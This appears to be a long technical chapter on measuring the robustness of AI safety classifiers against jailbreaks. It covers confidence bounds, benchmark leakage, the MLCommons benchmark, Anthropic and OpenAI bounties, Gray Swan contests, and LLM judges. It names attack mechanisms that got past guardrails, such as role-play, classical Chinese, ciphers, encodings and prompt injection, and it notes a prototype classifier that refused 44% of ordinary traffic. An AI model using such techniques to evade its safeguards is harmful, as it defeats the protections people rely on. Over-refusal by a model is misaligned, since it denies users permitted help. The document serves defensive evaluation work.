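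A tester who runs ten attack variants on 100 requests each makes 1,000 attempts but samples only ten variants. If none of the ten works, up to 26% of all such variants might still work.

Attackers don't choose their variants at random. FAR.AI's expert red-teamer had far more success than the program that combined the same building blocks at random. A bound for random combinations therefore doesn't apply to the attacks a skilled person could build from those blocks.

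Test results give no bound on the success rate of a mechanism that the testers left out, because it isn't in the population they sampled. If a thousand requests in English all fail, the success rate in Welsh might still be 100%.

Testing more mechanisms makes the bound cover more kinds of attack, but it still doesn't cover mechanisms nobody tried. If ten mechanisms were a random sample of all possible mechanisms and none worked, we could say with 95% confidence that at most 26% of all mechanisms work. Nobody has a complete list to sample from, so this calculation has no practical use.

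With a limited budget, testing more mechanisms also loosens the bound on each one. A developer with 1,000 tries can use them all on one mechanism and get a bound of 0.3%, or use 100 on each of ten and get a bound of 3% for each. The second test is usually better, because a 3% bound on nine mechanisms that would otherwise go untested is worth more than a tighter bound on the tenth.

### Public benchmarks leak into training

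Developers sometimes deliberately train a classifier on public benchmarks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Sangfor trained it on about 200,000 records, mostly from its own security team, and filled the gaps with samples from public safety benchmarks. Between April and June, the company monitored live traffic and found three jailbreak techniques that got past the guardrail: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, framing them as role-play, and disguising them in mathematical symbols. The guardrail's score on the public benchmarks it was trained on would not have helped predict these failures.

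The effect can be large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten publicly downloadable guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, and most of them put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a corporate security review. Each model classified each prompt once. The table shows the share of prompts that each of six models classified correctly.

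| Guardrail model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Qwen3Guard, the best model on the public prompts, was behind four others on the new ones.

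These gaps need some correction because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A model that rarely flags anything, such as LlamaGuard-3-8B, gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, which raises its public score. On harmful prompts alone, LlamaGuard-3-8B caught a little over a fifth of the public ones and about the same share of the new ones, so its gap almost disappears. Qwen3Guard's gap on harmful prompts is still between 54 and 62 points, depending on how it classified the ten harmless new prompts.

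Young suspects that training on the benchmarks caused the gap but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age. Most of the public prompts are openly harmful or use well-known jailbreaks, while the new ones sound like office work. Some of the new prompts may not be clearly harmful. In one published example, a supposed supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database, and a classifier could reasonably let that pass. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

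A better experiment would add new prompts in the same style as the public ones. If a classifier caught the public prompts but missed the new ones, memorisation would be the likely cause. If it caught both sets and missed only the office prompts, the cause would be an unfamiliar mechanism. Either result would be a reason to distrust the public score, but each would need a different fix.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise. The gap is a bad measure of that, since a classifier that catches nothing has a gap of zero. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, but caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and got a third of the harmless ones wrong. The catch rate on new attacks, at a fixed false-positive rate, would be a better basis for choosing a guardrail.

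*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even bigger drop, but it is weaker evidence. A detector from Protect AI had a perfect score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but it caught none of the harmful prompts in a second set. The detector was built to recognise prompt injections, and the second set consists of harmful requests, so it may have failed because it wasn't designed for that task.

A developer can avoid leaked prompts by having a language model write new ones, but new wording doesn't guarantee a new kind of attack. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure whether generated attacks were new in kind. They tested the Perspective API, a free service that scores online comments for toxicity. They took comments that lacked one type of toxic content, such as threats, and used several methods to generate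 new comments from them. A new comment counted as a full success only if it fooled the classifier and contained the missing type.

One of the language-model methods fooled the classifier between 35% and 49% of the time, but nearly always with the same type of content it had started from. No method fooled the classifier with a new type of content more than about 5% of the time. Lal and colleagues were looking for new types of toxic content rather than new attack mechanisms, and today's models are far more capable than the one they used. Their results are still a reason to check generated attacks for variety, because a high success rate can come from many versions of one idea.

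### A benchmark organised by mechanism

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses a fixed set of tests that deliberately covers several attack mechanisms. It sorts single-message attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards, into four families, eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms. It assigns each attack only to its dominant mechanism.

The benchmark also varies the subject of the request, applying every attack to requests in each of its 11 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. A developer who breaks down the results by both mechanism and subject can see which of the two the failures vary with.

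The first complete run used 264 seed prompts, 24 for each hazard. MLCommons implemented 12 attacks and analysed 11, because its automated judge couldn't handle the other. It tested eight open-weight models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger. Each model received the seed prompts both in plain form and inside the attacks.

The main measure is the Resilience Gap,

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack),

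where NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of answers that break none of the benchmark's rules. A positive gap means that the attacks made the model less safe. Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. These are the results for five of the hazards:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
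| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The models gave unsafe answers about sexual content 13 times as often as about violent crime when the requests were plain. Under attack, the two rates differed by one percentage point. A benchmark of plain requests would have made violent crime look like the subject that needed the least work.

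The unsafe response rate also varied widely between mechanisms. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and two kinds of small change to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The overall average of 18.65% is about half the highest rate. MLCommons notes that the rate for encodings may be low partly because models couldn't decode the request, in which case a more capable model could do worse.

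The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, but three of the larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The data can't distinguish between the possible reasons MLCommons suggests. The models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, the automated judge may have failed to understand disguised answers, or the models may have recognised the attack's format and refused because of it.

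The last possibility matters a great deal for a guardrail classifier. A classifier that blocks a request because of its format will also block harmless requests in that format, and it may miss the harmful request once the attacker drops the format. Alotaibi and Ahmed's classifier seems to have missed harmful requests in this way. Testers can check whether a classifier blocks harmless requests by putting some through the same attacks and counting how many it blocks.

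MLCommons tested whole models, not classifiers alone, so its figures can't measure how well any particular classifier works. But a developer can easily adapt the method by running the classifier on the plain and attacked versions of the same requests and comparing its catch rates. If it catches 98% of the plain mustard requests and 80% of the attacked ones, the gap is 18 percentage points. The developer should report both rates and the gap for each mechanism.

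The absolute rates are also hard to interpret because the judge made many errors and MLCommons didn't choose the seed prompts at random. It kept prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models in an earlier screening, and preferred those that most of the models had handled safely. So the 11.08% doesn't estimate how often these models answer harmful requests in general.

### When extra attacks add little

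FAR.AI's results are the best evidence against running more and more attacks. The random and expert pools revealed very similar patterns of weakness in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten combinations of model and domain (1 would mean identical rankings). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of weaknesses the random attacks had already exposed but found no new ones.

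The correlation rests on only ten combinations, and even if they were independent, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.98. All ten come from the two models that were easy to jailbreak, so the figure may not hold for well-defended ones. Both pools also used the same 67 building blocks, so the expert had no new mechanism to contribute. The result shows that better ways of combining the same blocks point to the same weak domains, but it doesn't show whether a new mechanism would.

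Alotaibi and Ahmed did use a different mechanism, a rewriting attack, but it added little for most of their safeguards. For every safeguard except the classifier, requests that only the genetic search broke outnumbered those that only the rewriting attack broke by about ten to one. The rewriting attack changed the conclusion only for the classifier, the one safeguard that had looked strong.

A single attack can be enough to expose a weak system. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the models, so most of the attacks would have shown a tester that the defences were poor. But *Jailbreak Foundry* also argues that some narrow gaps appear only when testers run many up-to-date attacks side by side.

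A developer can therefore start with two or three mechanisms and stop to fix the classifier if any of them gets through easily. More mechanisms are worth adding once the first few fail, because the developer can't yet tell whether the classifier is strong or just happens to recognise those particular attacks.

### What a fixed benchmark is good for

A public benchmark can still show that a classifier is bad. Training on leaked benchmark prompts can raise a classifier's score but is very unlikely to lower it, so a classifier that misses many well-known attacks is weak even if it trained on them. Running a public set first takes little time and can save a developer the expense of red-teaming a classifier that isn't ready.

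Fixed sets are also the best way to detect small changes between versions. Suppose an old classifier catches 950 of 1,000 attacks and its replacement catches 930. If the developer used a fresh sample of attacks for each version, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time between equally good classifiers. If the developer tests both versions on the same 1,000 attacks, they can compare the results attack by attack. Perhaps the new version misses 30 attacks that the old one caught and catches ten that the old one missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the decline is almost certainly real.

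A classifier's scores can be compared over time only if nothing else changes. The average Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. MLCommons warns against reading the drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, seed prompts, attacks and judge were all different. A developer who wants to track a classifier over several years needs one private set of attacks that never changes and never enters the training data. New attack mechanisms belong in a second set with its own score.

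## Running a human red-team exercise and reading its numbers

A fixed set of attacks can show whether a classifier has got better or worse at stopping those attacks, but it can't reveal weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet. Developers pay people to look for those. Typically, a few hundred outsiders get access to the guarded system, a list of forbidden questions and the chance of a prize. Afterwards the developer reports something like "nobody found a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours". How much this means depends on who took part, what they had to find, how much they could earn and how the developer counted the hours.

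Anthropic has published detailed results from a private bounty on a prototype classifier, a public challenge in February 2025, and bounties on four later systems.

### Choosing the people and the questions

The prototype bounty drew 800 applications, and Anthropic invited 405 people. According to Sharma and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus graded most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic accepted the highest scorers. Most of them had jailbroken language models before. If skilled testers fail to break the system, that is stronger evidence that it is robust. Selecting for ethics is sensible when participants might obtain real weapons information, though it also makes them less like real attackers.

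Of the 405 people, 183 counted as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three. The second condition did little to identify real attackers, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Someone who sent 15 everyday messages would have had about a 99% chance of at least three blocks.

An open contest can reach people whom organizers would not select from application forms. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the original Gray Swan Arena, a public platform where people win money for breaking AI models, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

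A "universal" jailbreak is harder to find when it must work on more questions. If an attack has an independent 80% chance of getting each answer, it will get all the answers 11% of the time with ten questions and 33% of the time with five. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required one prompt that answered ten questions, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required five. A win in the 2026 programme would therefore be weaker evidence of a general failure, but the absence of a win would be stronger evidence of robustness. Both programmes also required the prompt to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation, so an attack that got every answer but was flagged would not have won.

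Some of the prototype's ten questions were also far easier to get answered than others, so a developer could change the result by swapping a few. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

### Setting prizes and giving feedback

Participants in a red-team exercise look for the results that earn a reward. The prototype bounty offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got the model to answer, and an answer earned its full reward once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues concede that participants might have found more powerful attacks if they had had a reason to continue past that point.

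For their two most recent systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top prize to $35,000, added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail of an unguarded answer, and paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. This directs effort towards the most dangerous attacks, but a fall in the number of narrower attacks could then reflect the new payouts instead of a better classifier.

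OpenAI's two programmes reserved the $25,000 top prize for the first universal jailbreak. This encourages people to report quickly, but gives everyone else less reason to continue once somebody wins. The 2025 programme also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts, which gave participants a reason to report attacks that needed tailoring. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

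A developer can also pay people to find false alarms. In a 2025 contest on AI agents, Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for the participants who submitted the most distinct cases of a model refusing a harmless request. Such a contest is a good way to find harmless subjects that a classifier handles badly, but it can't measure a false-positive rate, because participants choose cases that will trigger a refusal.

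Feedback makes attacks easier to develop. In the prototype bounty, participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. In the public challenge, an automated grader told participants immediately whether their answers had passed. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions in an answer to find out whether they worked. When participants get this much feedback, their failure to break the system is stronger evidence that it is robust, but their success is weaker evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do.

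The drawback of a grader is that people start to attack it. In the prototype bounty, the highest-scoring reports mostly relied on rewording the question until it was harmless or producing answers so long that they happened to include many points on the marking scheme. In the mustard example, a tester might ask for everything about grinding seeds and collect points for equipment and timing without getting a recipe. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation, not the classifiers, had been the weakest part of their system.

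### Counting hours and attempts

Anthropic could not observe hundreds of people working at home, so it estimated their hours from its logs. It divided time into equal intervals and counted a person as working throughout any interval in which they sent a query. With ten-minute intervals, for example, someone who sends queries at 9:01, 9:04 and 9:25 is counted as working for 20 minutes.

The estimated hours depend heavily on the length of the interval, and Sharma and colleagues chose the length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" is cautious because it is the bottom of that range, but the whole range would be too high if participants exaggerated their hours.

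The definition of an attempt is just as important, even though attempts look easier to count. Cunningham and colleagues counted every query from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the access for something else. This makes the count depend on the classifier. It would miss a highly skilled attacker whose queries were almost never refused, and a classifier that flagged fewer queries would leave out more people.

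A single attempt also takes very little work. The exercise on Anthropic's final system had about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. Many were probably small edits or came from scripts.

Many attempts would also have failed without any safeguards. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from the prototype bounty and ran them on a model with no safety training. Only about 16% got an answer detailed enough to count, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The rate was about 14% with ordinary safety training, 2% with an input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The classifiers clearly helped, but most of the failed attempts can't be credited to them.

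### Deciding when to stop

The public challenge was scheduled to run for seven days. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. A five-day challenge with the same people and classifiers would have ended without a winner.

A developer should therefore fix the length of the exercise in advance, in days, hours or attempts, and continue to the end even after a success. Stopping at the first success distorts the measured success rate. Suppose one attempt in 100 works. If many developers each stop at their first success and divide one by the number of attempts so far, their estimates average about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. Extending an exercise that has had no successes until somebody succeeds has a similar effect. An ongoing programme such as OpenAI's has no natural end, so the developer needs to set reporting dates before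 seeing any results.

The classifier should also stay the same throughout the exercise. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge, although in a real deployment it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

### From the prototype to the public challenge

The prototype bounty lasted two months and produced 113 reports, of which Sharma and colleagues analysed 85. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. At the full detail of an unguarded model, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports.

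The 44% refusal rate makes the bounty result much less impressive. No company could sell an assistant that refused nearly half of ordinary requests, and the bounty didn't measure how the classifiers would perform at a usable threshold.

Anthropic then built a revised system, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. It cut the success rate of the 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. No single disguise in that test got answers to all ten of its target questions, which suggested the new classifiers might stop universal jailbreaks too.

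In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. (Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total apparently leaves out anyone who failed there.)

Four participants or teams passed all eight questions and shared $55,000. HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, describes their methods in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team used a universal jailbreak, one participant used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, and two combined several jailbreaks. The borderline jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions, and the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. The number of successes is therefore four, two or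 one, depending on what counts as universal.

The private bounty found no universal jailbreak and the public challenge found one, but this doesn't show that the later system was weaker. It is easiest to see why by counting people instead of attempts. With no successes among 183 active participants, the rule used earlier for failed attempts gives an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/183) ≈ 1.6%

on the share of similar people who would succeed. In the public challenge, one entrant in 339 found a universal jailbreak, or 0.3%. At that rate, a group of 183 would find none 58% of the time.

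The same calculation helps in planning a small exercise. The test plan for Cruet, the invented mustard classifier, has twelve testers. If none succeeds, the share of such people who could succeed within 40 hours might still be as high as 22%. A bound based on thousands of attempts would be much lower but more misleading, because one person's attempts all draw on the same knowledge and ideas.

### Comparing four later systems

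In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that got answers to at least six of the eight questions) per attempt. The oldest had separate input and output classifiers, and the second had a single exchange classifier. The third put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one, and the fourth used a probe as its first stage.

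The table gives exact 95% intervals for a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. These intervals are not from the paper.

| System | High-risk finds | Attempts | Finds per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
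| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system's rate is about a quarter of the oldest system's. Anthropic describes it as the lowest of any approach the company has tested, which is true of the measured rates. But the final system's rate is based on a single find, and the intervals for the two systems mostly overlap.

If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the oldest, the expected number of finds in 198,000 attempts would be

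λ = 13 × 198 / 695 ≈ 3.7.

Under the Poisson model, the probability of one find or none is

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) ≈ 0.12.

A result at least this good would therefore occur by luck about 12% of the time. This figure is slightly too favourable to the new system because it treats the old rate as exact, although that rate comes from only 13 finds. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates raises the figure to about 15%.

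One more or one fewer find makes a large difference with numbers this small. If the red-teamers had found nothing, the 12% would have been 2.5%. With one find, they would have needed about 254,000 attempts to bring the figure below 5%.

The comparison between the two newest systems is even weaker. At the cascade's rate of finds, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one find 48% of the time, so the data give no reason to think that adding the probe improved robustness.

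Finding no universal jailbreaks is also limited evidence of robustness. Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system were universal, meaning they got answers to all eight questions. At the same rate per attempt, 198,000 attempts would have a 32% chance of producing no universal jailbreak. For the 569,000 attempts that the cascade withstood, the chance is only 4%. But experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, so even a result unlikely to be luck applies only to the kind of people who took part.

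### Why discovery times are hard to compare

The four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the red-teamers' own estimates, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreaks for the other two systems during the bounty, so the times for those systems are for high-risk vulnerabilities in general. These took an average of 33 hours to find for the cascade, and the only one found for the final system took 30 hours. The times for the first two systems therefore aren't comparable with those for the last two, and the drop from 100 hours to 33 doesn't show that robustness fell.

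Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare the quickest find for each system, and by this measure the final system did best. The exchange classifier's other vulnerability must therefore have taken less than 30 hours to find, so its 100-hour figure makes it look much better than it should. The quickest find also depends on the amount of testing, because with more people and more attempts, someone is likely to get lucky sooner. The final system had the fewest attempts of the four.

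Thirty hours is also less than a working week, so this discovery time doesn't show that a novice with 40 hours to spare can't break the system. That claim would need other support, such as evidence that the person who found the attack was unusually skilled.

### Dependent attempts and changing rules

The Poisson calculation assumes that finds are independent, which they almost certainly weren't. A person who discovers a weakness can turn it into several reports, and participants who use similar methods tend to succeed or fail together. If the oldest system's 13 finds came from only five separate ideas, for example, we would expect 1.4 ideas in 198,000 attempts instead of 3.7 finds. The chance of seeing one or none would then be 58%.

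The exercises also differed in ways that could have moved the rate in either direction. The guarded model changed twice, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two exercises, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and marking schemes for practice. They found that the practice material improved submissions, which should have increased the number of finds. Paying less for attacks that answered only some of the questions may have reduced it. The switch from ordinary API credits to free access through a special model name was partly meant to prevent misuse, so it may have changed how many irrelevant queries were counted.

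Despite all this, exchange classifiers more likely than not made the system harder to break, perhaps by a factor of about two, though that factor is very uncertain. The three systems with exchange classifiers had eight finds in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system, which had none. If all four had the same underlying rate, the oldest would account for at least 13 of the 21 finds about 4.5% of the time. Grouping the systems after seeing the results makes this evidence less convincing than a planned test would be, and dependence between finds weakens it further. But there is also a good technical reason to expect an improvement, since an exchange classifier can detect disguises that the older pair of classifiers could not.

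The final system's safeguards used only 3.5% as much computation as the oldest system's, with no sign of a loss in robustness. That may be enough for a developer, but a small loss remains possible because the final system's interval includes rates somewhat higher than the oldest system's 0.0187.

### Public contests in the Gray Swan Arena

Few developers can recruit hundreds of testers themselves, but public contests offer a shared pool. The Arena's first competition drew 631 participants and 100,000 jailbreak attempts on 25 models, with $40,000 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2024). Kahn reports that testers jailbroke some open-source Chinese models within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but were usually jailbroken within about a day.

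Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 contest for prompt injection attacks on AI agents, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. A person had to supervise each agent under test, and Gray Swan excluded anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

In an earlier contest of this kind, 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that every model failed at least once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who wrote up a large public contest on these attacks, include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. This cooperation lets many organisations learn from the same attackers, but it also means that companies with models to defend help to pay for the contests and interpret the results.

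Success was unevenly distributed in the Arena's next contest, in November 2026. Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Because the breaks were concentrated among these people, treating the 5.7 million messages as independent trials would produce a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

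The overall success rate was 2.8% per message, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The overall rate is thousands of times the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's final system, but the two rates measure different things. An Arena break is a single success, while a high-risk vulnerability must yield answers to at least six questions about weapons.

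Changes in the pool of testers can also look like changes in the models. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000, but only because the company has worked to keep it engaged. If the best attackers lose interest, success rates will fall even if the safeguards stay the same. A developer can check for this by including an old, unchanged system in every contest. If that system becomes harder to break, the pool of testers has probably become less skilled.

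Public contests also can't test a classifier around a model that lacks safety training, because anyone who got past the classifier would receive fully harmful answers. Everything in Gray Swan's public Arena has guardrails, and the company runs private contests for unguarded models with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

### What people find and what automated search finds

In the first Constitutional Classifiers work, people exploited the marking scheme and uncovered the bug that let text through after a flag, faults that the automated test was not designed to detect. In the public challenge, they got past the classifiers with ciphers, role-play, innocent substitutes for sensitive words, and prompt injection. None of these ideas was new, but one team combined or adapted its methods well enough to get all eight answers, which no single disguise in the synthetic test had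 done. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers need regular human testing alongside synthetic tests, because if they rely on a limited set of synthetic cases, they may fit their classifiers to those cases.

Automated search is better at work that takes many repeated attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's boundary-point attack used nearly as many queries to find one universal jailbreak as people made in all their attempts on the oldest system in the table. The human attempts produced four universal jailbreaks and nine other high-risk vulnerabilities, so people got more from each query. But the automated queries cost $330, while a person could earn tens of thousands of dollars for a single find. The comparison is rough because the $330 excludes the work of developing the method.

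Automated tests are also much easier to repeat under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* could compare four companies' models directly because each faced the same attacks. Human testers, by contrast, learn from one exercise to the next and respond to changes in the prizes.

The two methods overlap in practice. Some participants in the prototype bounty used other language models to develop their attacks. Gray Swan's 2025 Arena rules banned automated tools, required people to write every attack by hand, and prohibited sharing jailbreaks before the prizes were awarded. Such rules make it easier to measure what individuals can do alone, but the results probably understate what real attackers can do, because real attackers can use scripts and exchange ideas. A developer who wants to know whether the system would withstand those attackers should allow both automated tools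 and sharing, and record which successful attacks depended on them.

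## Judging whether an attack succeeded

An attack can get past the classifier and still fail, because the system may return a refusal, an answer to a different question, or an answer too vague to use. The attack succeeds only if the answer is harmful, addresses the original request, and contains enough detail to help someone act on it. Evaluators have to check thousands of answers against these criteria, so most use a language model as the judge.

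Early studies used a much simpler test. They counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't open with a stock refusal phrase, so the ketchup recipe would pass. Other studies reused classifiers built to detect toxic language, which would miss a mustard recipe because it contains none.

### Grading against an unguarded answer

Most serious tests now compare the answer an attack produces with what the model would say without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues asked a helpful-only model the forbidden question five times. A language model listed the key points of each answer by topic, leaving out general knowledge and anything already in the question. It then merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping what most of the answers shared. The grader translates any coded answer into plain English, then gives the attack one point for each rubric topic the answer covers.

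A typical unguarded answer covers about two-thirds of the merged rubric, so attacks are judged against the average unguarded score rather than full marks. If the mustard rubric has 12 topics and unguarded answers cover eight on average, an attack would have needed to cover four to succeed under the half-detail rule in Anthropic's bounty programme.

The synthetic attacks in the same paper, which had a 4.4% success rate, were judged by a more lenient standard than the bounty attacks: a quarter of the unguarded average and at least two topics. But the synthetic test also had a final check that the bounty lacked, in which a language model confirmed that the answer addressed the original question. Sharma and colleagues found that separating this check from the counting of topics reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful. The check might also have caught some of the padded and reworded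 answers that earned points in the bounty.

The half-detail rule adjusts sensibly for questions with short answers, but it treats every topic as equally important. An answer that covers half the topics may leave out the one step a novice couldn't guess, while one that covers fewer may contain everything that is hard to find elsewhere.

The threshold for success also depends on the model. If next year's unguarded assistant covers 16 topics instead of eight, a new rubric would require eight points, and an answer with six would change from a success to a failure even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. A developer who compares versions over time should also keep grading against the old rubric.

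### Six judges on the same answers

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six published judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one, modified so that it wouldn't refuse to read harmful text.

The best judge, JADES, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

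JailbreakBench's result on the second set shows why accuracy can mislead. The set has 330 answers, none of them refusals, and 73 are real successes. JailbreakBench judged 85.5% of the answers correctly, but a judge that called every answer a failure would have been right on 78%. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench called successes were failures.

Mu concludes that structure makes a judge better. That is probably right, but JailbreakRadar is structured around three separate criteria and also did badly. One of those criteria is met by an answer that merely expresses willingness to help, so its definition of success may be the problem. Each set of answers also came from researchers who had proposed one of the six judges, though JADES did best on its competitor's set as well as its own.

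### How FAR.AI checked its judge

For the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini give each answer three scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how fully the answer complies, the second how relevant it is to the original request, and the third how many of the harmful points in a rubric it contains. An attack succeeds only if the first two scores reach 0.75 and the third reaches 0.5.

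Requiring an attack to pass on all three scores makes false positives rare, but a real success is rejected if it fails on any one of them. If each score wrongly rejected 8% of real successes, independently of the others, the three together would reject about 22%.

To measure the errors, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers, and a second person labelled a fifth of them again. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With this mix of labels, that means they gave the same verdict about 90% of the time.

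The judge disagreed with the first human label on 84 answers. Reviewers then relabelled those answers without seeing either verdict. They upheld the human label on 58 of the 74 answers that the judge had called failures and on eight of the ten it had called successes. After these corrections, the judge agreed with the labels on 89.0% of answers. It called 2.3% of the failures successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

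The second review was blind, but it covered only cases where the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so it could only raise the judge's measured accuracy. It would have missed any mistake they both made. The reviewers overturned 18 of the 84 human labels they checked, so it would have been worth rechecking a sample of the other 516.

The labellers were experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology. They checked whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, but not whether it was correct.

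### What missed successes do to a score

If an attack truly works on a share t of requests, and the judge makes its errors evenly, the attack's average score will be

score = t × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − t) × false-positive rate.

With FAR.AI's error rates, an attack that truly works 75% of the time would score

0.75 × 0.764 + 0.25 × 0.023 ≈ 58%.

Solving the formula for t shows that an attack would need a true success rate of

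(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 98%

to average the 75% that makes a jailbreak universal. The published counts could therefore be well below the real numbers. This is an inference from the error rates, not something FAR.AI measured, and those rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 18.7% to 29.3%. At the lower end, the required success rate is 92%. At the upper end, even a perfect attack would average only 71% and would need luck to qualify.

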